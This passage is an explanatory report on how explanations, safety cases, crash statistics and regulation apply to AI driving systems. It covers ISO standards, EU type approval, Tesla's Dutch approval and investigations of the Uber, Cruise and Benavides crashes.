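A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds one for SimLingo, a driving VLA that also accepts instructions in words. The researchers first listed what SimLingo is supposed to do and nine situations in which it might go wrong, such as changing lanes or reversing. They then took the broad claim that SimLingo is safe enough to use and kept dividing it into narrower claims, such as that it rejects dangerous instructions at an intersection, until a piece of evidence could support each one.

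They also wrote down the conditions under which the argument holds, including that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator. That condition matters because SimLingo was among the six planners that hardly changed their paths for a pedestrian when Yang, Huang and colleagues tested them on recordings of real streets.

For the car at the junction, a safety case might include the claim that the team searched for dangerous shortcuts and repaired the ones it found. Explanations are well suited to this search because not every lead has to be right. If a heat map highlights the van, the engineer removes the van and measures the result. If the lead is false, she loses an afternoon. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the flags were correct. That rate would be unacceptable as proof of a fault, but it is quite good for a list of things to check.

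Explanations can also help the team choose test scenarios. Twenty features that are each present or absent, such as a van, rain or a cyclist, give more than a million combinations. An explanation that singles out the pedestrian and the van reduces these to four. But a wrong explanation could lead the team away from the real fault, so the team should still spend part of its testing time on randomly chosen scenes.

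After a repair, the team can run the same four scenes again to check whether the van still affects the speed. The retrained network may now slow for the white stripes of the crossing instead, so the team also has to look for new shortcuts.

An explanation cannot support a claim about how often rare failures happen. Suppose that a car misjudges one pedestrian in a million, and a team inspects explanations of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. There is a 99% chance that none of those encounters is a failure. In that case, the explanations could all be perfectly faithful and reassuring, but the team would have learned almost nothing about the one-in-a-million failure.

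### Counting crashes

To establish how often a car fails, someone has to count failures, and for deaths this takes an enormous amount of driving. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a fleet needs

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

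without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published this calculation in 2016. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have an 11% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would not establish with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than average. The comparison is also rough, because the national death rate covers fast rural roads where robotaxis seldom drive. It also includes people who died because someone else ran into them, so a fair count for a robotaxi fleet has to include such deaths too.

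Less severe crashes are much more common, so far fewer miles are needed to show a difference. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless cars with human driving. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is much stronger evidence of safety than any explanation could provide, and gathering it did not require knowing why the cars acted as they did. But the data come from Waymo and end in January 2025, before the company entered most of the cities it now serves.

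A fleet that drives four million miles a week would take well over a year to cover 275 million, and few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long. Miles driven by an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the two drive alike. Running both versions on the same edited scenes can reveal some of the differences, so explanations can complement crash statistics.

### What the engineering standards require

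The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for cars. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera network that misses pedestrians at dusk. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard but does not define these for AI. Explanations relate to this standard indirectly, in that engineers have to identify the conditions that trigger a hazard and an explanation may help them find some.

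ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. ISO (2024) says in the introduction that it cannot set detailed requirements because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document instead gives principles for building an argument specific to each project, and covers what to do when a company retrains a model. Priyadershi and colleagues report that one of its annexes treats explainability as a safety-related property. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

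A company can apply ISO/PAS 8800 without explaining much. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a network that detects stop signs, basing the argument on requirements, data and tests rather than explanations. He starts with the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives requirements for the network. For instance, it must detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The training images must cover each workable combination of rain, fog, glare and damage. He also describes tests on images prepared by people who did not develop the network.

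An explanation might still have helped, because the images in the example come from German roads and the car is for Britain. If nearly every German stop sign stood beside a thick white line, the network could learn to detect the line instead of the sign, and test images from the same roads would not expose the mistake. An engineer who erased the sign, kept the line, and checked whether the network still reported a stop sign would find the mistake quickly.

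*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Hawkins can do this for a stop sign, but it is much harder for a planner that must handle everything on the road. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are also incomplete for language models in cars, partly because such models can respond too slowly.

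Priyadershi and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods could supply the evidence that these standards call for. They derived 19 criteria from the three ISO documents and from AMLAS, a guide to safety arguments for machine learning. One criterion, for example, is that the output must contain a directed chain from a condition such as glare to the dangerous behaviour. They then scored six kinds of method:

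| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graph (arrows from causes to effects) | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Stated reasoning | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Some researchers conclude that engineers need causal methods for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents, while other methods do as well or better at the remaining four stages, such as monitoring the car as it drives. Even an accurate ranked list of factors does not show a chain of causes.

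The scores deserve less confidence. Priyadershi and colleagues, all NVIDIA employees, did the scoring themselves and acknowledge that a looser reading of "causal" would have favoured causal methods less. They scored only the type of output, so a causal graph with every arrow in the wrong place would score the same as a correct one.

The causal graph fitted to the paper's own data connected only three of the seven disturbances to the car's path, but comparing the disturbed clips with the clean ones showed that all seven had an effect. This comparison is an experiment and shows causes directly, because the disturbed clips differed from the clean ones only through deliberate alterations. The paper describes it as correlational, which understates its strength as evidence. An engineer who can rerun the model may get better evidence from a simple before-and-after test than from a sophisticated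 graph.

Omeiza and Kunze describe UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, as taking a safety case approach. In a safety case, an explanation is evidence for a particular claim, and the company has to argue that the explanation is good enough to support that claim.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025), published in September 2025, covers explainability in AI generally. It defines explainability as a property that enables a given audience to "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". On this definition, a heat map might explain something to an engineer but nothing to a passenger. A fluent but false sentence should not qualify, because its reader has not learned the system's reasons. The specification is guidance, and its list of methods is not exhaustive. One part covers how to evaluate the component that produces the explanations.

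### Whether assurance needs explanations

Some researchers think a safety case for a neural network is impossible without explanations. A contribution to *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) proposed "Explainability first!" as a better slogan than "Safety first!", at least from an outside assessor's point of view. In ordinary software, an assessor can trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and to that code's tests. In a neural network, the assessor can trace a requirement no further than the weights. Kuznietsov and colleagues likewise call explainable AI "an essential tool" for meeting the requirements of safe and trustworthy driving.

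The rarity of failures partly supports this view, because a company that can't drive enough miles to measure the risk before each release needs another reason to believe that the car is safe. A faithful global explanation would be a very good reason, but researchers have produced few for driving models. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warned that nobody could guarantee precise explanations of a model, and that the field still lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. The tests above fill part of that gap by checking explanations one scene at a time.

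*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the neural network in a pedestrian emergency braking system without relying on explanations of the network's outputs. So explanations are not strictly necessary, at least for narrow tasks. A person can look at an image and tell whether SMIRK or Hawkins's sign detector was right. But there is often no single right answer to how fast a car should pass a parked van, so the case for knowing the planner's reasons is stronger.

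Kuznietsov and colleagues agree that no single method is enough. They warn that heat maps, attention maps and SHAP-style scores are "neither consistent nor necessarily correct", and propose a framework called SafeX that combines several methods. Each module of the car gets its own monitor, and a central system uses the results to answer users' questions and warn of errors. In one version, a second network with a concept layer checks whether the camera network has missed a pedestrian. A decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, checks the planner's decisions. If a monitor finds behaviour it can't verify, a simpler, more readable function can take over.

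SafeX is a proposed design, and it assumes separate modules, so a company with an end-to-end model would have few places to attach the monitors. Its benefit also depends on the layers failing at different times. If the camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in ten, together they miss one in 10,000, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If both were trained on the same daytime recordings, they may miss the same people at dusk, and together they could miss close to one in 1,000. A readable monitor at least lets an engineer look for that shared weakness before the car is on the road.

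## What do regulators require a manufacturer to explain?

Regulators in the European Union and the United States require manufacturers to explain a good deal about how they built and tested a car, but very little about why its network made a particular decision. In the European Union, a national authority must certify a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Officials can demand explanations during this process, called type approval. American regulators mostly let manufacturers certify their own vehicles and step in later if something goes wrong.

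### The EU rules for driverless vehicles

The main EU text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers driverless vehicles that operate within a set area, such as robotaxis, or on a fixed route between two hubs, as well as cars that park themselves. It does not cover a Tesla whose driver has to supervise.

The manufacturer must explain the system's functions, its control strategies and its safety concept. Most of the required documents, such as a parts list and a diagram of the connections, would suit any complicated machine. But the manufacturer must also list every input to the automated driving system (ADS), with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour".

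For a modular car, an engineer could write that description from the planner's rules. For an end-to-end model, the difficulty depends on what counts as a variable. If the whole front camera is one variable, "the system uses it to detect road users" might be enough, but the authority would learn almost nothing from it. If every pixel is a variable, nobody could write the description. Between these extremes, the manufacturer could give a more useful answer by switching off one camera, or changing the speed reading, and reporting how far the planned path moves. The regulation does not prescribe such a test.

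The authority then spot-checks that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the system implements it. The manufacturer can keep the detailed safety analysis confidential and on its own premises, as long as inspectors can read it there. Assessors must know the ISO standards on malfunctions and on inadequate design, but the regulation does not list machine learning among the skills they need. An assessor without machine learning training may not notice when an understandable and logical argument is wrong about what the network responds to.

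*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives authorities guidance on judging whether a manufacturer's evidence is correct and complete. The authority checks the coverage and robustness of the manufacturer's tests, samples the results and runs some tests itself.

The tests include a pedestrian dummy that crosses the lane at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy that crosses at 15 km/h. The European Commission also requires the vehicle to anticipate risks from pedestrians who are hidden from view, so a car that slows for a parked van because someone may be behind it is doing what the law requires. A car that has learned just to slow for vans would behave the same way in that test, and would fail only when a pedestrian stood in the open. The authority can choose its own test conditions, so it can already run the scene with and without the van.

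Once on the road, the vehicle must record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, system failures and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Each record includes the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h near a pedestrian is not on the list unless it counts as an emergency manoeuvre, so the car at the junction might record no reason. The regulation also doesn't define what a reason has to contain, so a code for "obstacle detected" might be enough even if the car mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

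Until March 2026, these rules let manufacturers register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules that month, lifting the limit for self-parking cars only. It also restricts these cars to 30 km/h and adds tests for parking areas. In one test, the tester places the smallest road user that the system can detect in eight positions, such as behind a curve on a ramp, and the car must stop each time. Like the original rules, these additions limit where and how the car may drive and require tests of what it does there.

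### Approving behaviour instead of mechanisms

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses the 2022 regulation as a response to opacity. He starts from three sources of opacity identified by the sociologist Jenna Burrell: company secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the workings of machine learning itself. He adds a fourth, behaviour that emerges only when a car meets other people on an open road. Even a complete explanation of the network would not remove this fourth source, because it would not show what other people on the road will do.

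According to Eriksson, the EU responds in three ways. It limits the conditions in which the car may drive itself, it tests how the whole system behaves in set scenarios instead of examining how the components work, and it moves part of the testing onto public roads, where monitoring continues after approval. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after the car is on sale, with the public as subjects in an experiment.

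The description fits the regulation well, although the regulation does partly address mechanisms by requiring the manufacturer to document the architecture and the decision-making process. The word "experiment" is unnecessarily harsh, because faults in ordinary cars also emerge after sale and learner drivers practise among the public. But his criticism is stronger for a network that the company retrains, because each new version can have new faults. Monitoring after sale also finds a dangerous shortcut only once it has caused trouble.

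### Why the AI Act adds little

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have, among other things, logging, human oversight and enough transparency for the user to interpret the output. However, most of the Act does not apply to a network that steers a car. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's main laws on vehicle approval and safety.

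The remaining provisions instruct the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Manufacturers can't breach this instruction, because it is addressed only to the Commission. The amendment on self-parking cars came too early to show how the Commission will follow it, since under the Act as adopted these provisions were to apply from August 2026.

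Article 86 of the Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions, in areas such as hiring and credit. This right does not extend to how a car drives.

### Data protection law and the braking decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough.

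The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

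This right is unlikely to apply to the car at the junction. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of someone's personal data and that affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The pedestrian's image may be personal data if someone could identify her, but a car that slows has not significantly affected her. A collision would, but a court would still have to decide whether keeping to 50 km/h was a decision about her, based on her data, and C-203/22 does not settle that. In a supervised car, the driver can override the system, so the decision is probably not solely automated. The GDPR is more likely to apply when a company uses someone's driving records to price their insurance.

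The ruling gives some support to Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind. The court suggested that it could be transparent enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The loan example in their paper closely fits that description.

But the court left the judgement to the national court in each case, and the explanation must still reflect the procedure actually used. A single counterfactual may not do that, because it can be true and still leave out a second cause. So a company can't assume that any counterfactual will satisfy the GDPR. This has little practical importance for driving, because the GDPR seldom requires an explanation there. It would also be of little use to tell a pedestrian that the car would not have slowed if they had not been there.

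### Rules outside the EU

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems that covers cars, buses, lorries and some small vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. The regulation had not taken effect by early December. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the text relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale. A manufacturer can choose whether to include explanations as evidence in a safety case.

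Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety standard. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally, and a named company is then responsible for how it drives. In 2025, ministers aimed to have the whole system working by the second half of 2027. The Act does not require a reason for each decision, but it makes it a crime for the company to give false information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information. A company could therefore be breaking the law if it submitted reassuring heat maps that it knew had failed a randomisation test.

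In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which measures how well a self-driving system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate afterwards and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the safety data the agency collects.

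California goes further and requires a permit to test or deploy driverless cars. Companies testing there have had to report each time the system disengaged or the human driver took over, and describe the cause. These descriptions are among the few explanations of individual failures that the public can read. The companies write them, though, and a phrase such as "unsafe planned path" identifies what went wrong but not why.

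### How the Dutch authority approved Tesla's system

The clearest recent test of these ideas is the Dutch vehicle authority RDW's approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), an end-to-end model. The approval came on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026), and was at first valid only in the Netherlands. RDW stresses that the system assists the driver and does not make the car self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but remain responsible.

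Driver assistance systems of this kind normally have to meet UN Regulation 171. *ADAS L2 developments*, by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), gives two reasons why an end-to-end model may not meet all of it. Engineers sometimes can't practically bind such a model to specific limits, and traditional tests work badly because the results are hard to repeat. Tesla makes a similar argument in *Article 39*, an online collection of its evidence, and asks for five exemptions. These would let the system start manoeuvres by itself without asking for hands on the wheel, both on motorways and on other roads, as long as a camera can watch the driver. The system could also start manoeuvres when the driver seems distracted, corner harder than the rules allow, and sometimes exceed the speed limit to match the traffic.

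Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation permits such exemptions. The manufacturer has to state why the new technology is incompatible with the rules, describe its implications for safety, and present test results proving that it is at least as safe as the rules require. Tesla therefore did not have to explain why its network behaves as it does.

The officials describe an assessment that included an audit of the company, reviews of its safety concept and simulation tools, tests on a track and on public roads, and a "driving behaviour exam". According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority spent more than 3,000 hours on tests, made more than 1,000 test runs, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It compared the system with recent Teslas that lacked it but had the safety features Europe requires. Its own data experts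 also reviewed Tesla's statistics.

The eight studies in Tesla's published evidence measure things such as crashes, hard braking, lane changes and speed, and none examines the causes of the network's decisions. These measures are reasonable for a claim about equivalent safety, but the results support that claim less strongly than they appear to.

In North America, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, time of day or traffic, and that the results are not causal estimates. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every car, however driven, crashes once per million miles on easy streets and four times per million on hard ones. If owners use the system on easy streets for 90% of its miles,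 but drive themselves equally on both, the rates are

with the system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles
driving manually: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 crashes per million miles

The system appears to prevent 48% of crashes although it prevents none.

Tesla's engineers also drove 793,000 miles with the system in eight European countries, with no collision that Tesla attributes to it. By the same calculation that gave 275 million miles for deaths, this rules out only a rate above one collision per 264,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have such a collision about every 26 years. The engineers could take over whenever a crash seemed likely, so the figure measures the engineer and the system together. Seven researchers told Reuters that the European data could not be used to compare crash rates, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe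 approval faces safety doubts* (2026).

RDW says it did not rely only on Tesla's data. Its own tests may well be better evidence, but outsiders can't judge them. *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, which Reuters published in August, reports that RDW declined to describe how it had evaluated the tests, citing its duty to protect manufacturers' information. Emails that Reuters obtained showed Tesla pressing for secrecy from late 2024. RDW replied that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Its public conclusion also became weaker between April, when it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and June, when it called it "at least as safe". The weaker version would still meet the legal test if the comparison systems comply with the rules.

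A manufacturer can easily defend keeping its network's design secret, since a competitor could copy it, but a competitor would probably gain little from knowing how many times the car failed to yield at a crossing. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, made two requests to RDW that can be answered without examining the network's internals. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, ETSC asked RDW to publish evidence of safety benefits beyond those of automatic braking and lane keeping, which are already compulsory, and to explain how the system judges whether a driver's hands are ready to take the wheel.

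After the approval, RDW made Tesla report monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", although RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. At the average American death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no incidents provides almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

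One clear change followed monitoring and criticism, and may have resulted from them. France had objected to the system's speeding and to its weak checks on the driver's attention. In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cap on how far the car can exceed the speed limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum fell from 75 to 55 km/h. Nobody had to explain why the network exceeded the speed limit. The cap also shows that engineers can hold an end-to-end model to some specific limits, which weakens the general argument for exemptions.

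RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving (RDW, *News*). By late November, 12 of the 27 EU countries supported the system, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). Approval across the EU needs 15 countries with 65% of the population, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for a vote.

### What to ask for alongside an explanation

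Regulators may still receive explanations, because manufacturers can include them in a safety case or show them in a demonstration. The evidence on each method suggests a different follow-up request:

| If the manufacturer offers | The regulator should also ask for |
| --- | --- |
| Heat maps | The same maps after randomising the network's weights |
| Concept scores | Each concept's error rate, and the car's response when someone resets its score |
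| Stated reasons | The planned path after someone edits the reason but not the images |
| A counterfactual | Several others, and how the search defined a small change |
| Crash statistics | Where, when and in what weather each group drove |

Who chooses the examples matters as much as the method, because a manufacturer can easily find 20 scenes in which the explanation holds up. The authority can instead draw scenes at random from recordings, and it doesn't need many. If an explanation fails its intervention test in 5% of scenes, the chance of seeing no failure in 60 random scenes is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Much rarer failures would need many more scenes, and sampling can't find failures that are missing from the recordings.

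The answers also need to state which software version they apply to. Gouweleeuw and Mostert list the effect of updates on the exemptions as part of RDW's work after approval. A regulator that relied on an explanation should ask for the tests of that explanation again when the software is updated.

### Whether to make explanations compulsory

The best argument for a legal duty to explain is that scenario tests cover only the scenarios someone thought of. A car can pass every test with a pedestrian while responding to the van beside her instead of the pedestrian herself. A faithful explanation might reveal this fault before anyone is hurt. Companies have little commercial reason to look for faults that the authority won't notice. A duty would also give suppliers a reason to develop better explanation methods.

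A law needs a test of compliance, and the easy tests favour less faithful models. If the law required a car's stated reasons to match its behaviour, ORION would have complied more often than Alpamayo-1.5 in the simulator tests. Yet ORION was the less faithful model, since the meaning of its text hardly affected its path. An inspector who judged explanations by their plausibility would make the same mistake, and manufacturers would soon learn to train their models to pass the inspection.

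A strict duty to explain could also keep a safer car off the road. If an opaque car had 20 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers had 100, banning it for lack of an explanation would be hard to justify to the people affected by the 80 extra crashes. This argument depends on good crash data, which a new system doesn't have, so it is much stronger for Waymo's established fleet than for a company applying for its first approval.

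Requiring manufacturers to let the authority test the model seems better than requiring them to explain it. The manufacturer would provide a working copy of the driving software, and the authority would remove pedestrians, vans and lane markings from scenes it chooses and measure how the software's output changes. EU inspectors can already examine confidential safety analyses on the manufacturer's premises and could run these tests there too, so trade secrets are not a decisive objection. An explanation of the model would help inspectors decide which objects to remove first.

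Such tests require staff who understand neural networks, and their time costs money. RDW once billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work. The News International reports that Tesla disputed the invoice and that RDW proposed a less thorough review.

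## What can an explanation prove after a crash?

A regulator can choose its own test scenes, but a crash investigator has one scene and whatever data the car and its maker kept. Three American cases show what investigators and lawyers have used so far. None of the cars gave reasons in words, and none of the cases depended on a heat map.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator at the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down until about a second before the crash.

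Uber's system was modular, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* contains a timeline that investigators built from its data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, several changes | Standing still or along the next lane |
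| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. That error alone need not have been fatal, because a car should avoid bicycles and unknown objects too. The worse problem was that the system predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road.

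The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

Investigators could see in the logs that the classification changed, but they needed Uber's description of the design to learn that each change erased the tracking history. The logs and the description together do not explain why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Uber did not need that explanation to fix the fault in the predictions. It had the software keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed.

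An end-to-end model would have left a thinner record:

| Entry in Uber's data | Would an end-to-end model leave it? |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor data, speed, steering and braking | Yes, if the company stores them |
| The operator's actions | Yes |
| The car's planned path | Yes |
| The woman's classification and predicted movement | Only as auxiliary outputs, which the planner may not have used |
| The loss of her tracking history | No |
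| The one-second wait | Only if a separate program imposed it |

An investigator could see from such a record that the planned path continued towards the woman, but not whether the network had failed to detect her or had detected her and predicted that she would stay out of the way. To find out, the investigator would have to run the network again.

### The dragging in San Francisco

In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her first and thrown her into the robotaxi's lane. Cruise (2024) released a technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two documents. In this shortened version, zero is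 the moment the robotaxi hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −4.8 | The system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
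| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent traced the dragging to two errors. Just before the impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the relevant lidar sensors, so the collision detection system got her position wrong and registered a side impact. This triggered a move to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but it moved anyway because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

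This is a good explanation, and the system's modular design makes it possible. It identifies specific errors that engineers could correct. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. An end-to-end network that had learned what to do after a collision might have left no entry for "side impact".

Good data did not settle whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it would have avoided contact if it had received a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time to stop, but Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, since the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the deadline for braking. Its claim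 that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because it allows two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. The public version of its review is also heavily redacted. Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the law firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

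Even an unaltered recording can mislead. Cruise's leaders knew by the next morning that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. According to Quinn Emanuel, they intended to play regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Journalists got a version that ended just before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

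### What carried the case against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a car with a human driver. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

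Tesla's best evidence was data from the car. CleanTechnica's *Florida judge denies Tesla motion for summary judgement in wrongful death suit* (2025) reports that the data showed McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph and then used the accelerator to go faster. Tesla argued that he had overridden the system and caused the crash himself. Pedal readings can be powerful evidence. After a later fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

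The plaintiffs' lawyers said their most important evidence was a video that combined the crash with data from the same car's Autopilot computer, according to a CBS report that Pixel Envy quotes. Tesla had said it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker hired by the lawyers found them on a copy of the computer's contents. The data were marked for deletion, and the copy showed that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision within moments (FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes the passage). Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. The lawyers argued that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe but failed to warn McGee, as Fortune (2025) reported when the trial began.

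Claims of defective design and failure to warn went to trial. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary, lists three alleged design defects, which the plaintiffs supported with expert opinions:

- A driver whom Autopilot had locked out for keeping his hands off the wheel could turn it back on by shifting into park and then into drive.
- Drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for.
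- It did not warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles.

A jury can decide all three without knowing why the network produced any particular output. An explanation of the network would have mattered more if Autopilot had failed to detect the Tahoe and the plaintiffs had needed to show what it responded to instead. The defence law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* says the judge relied partly on Tesla's marketing when she let the jury consider punitive damages.

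In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Compensation was about $43 million, so that limit would reduce the total to about $172 million.

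### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Cars already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. The new Directive expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

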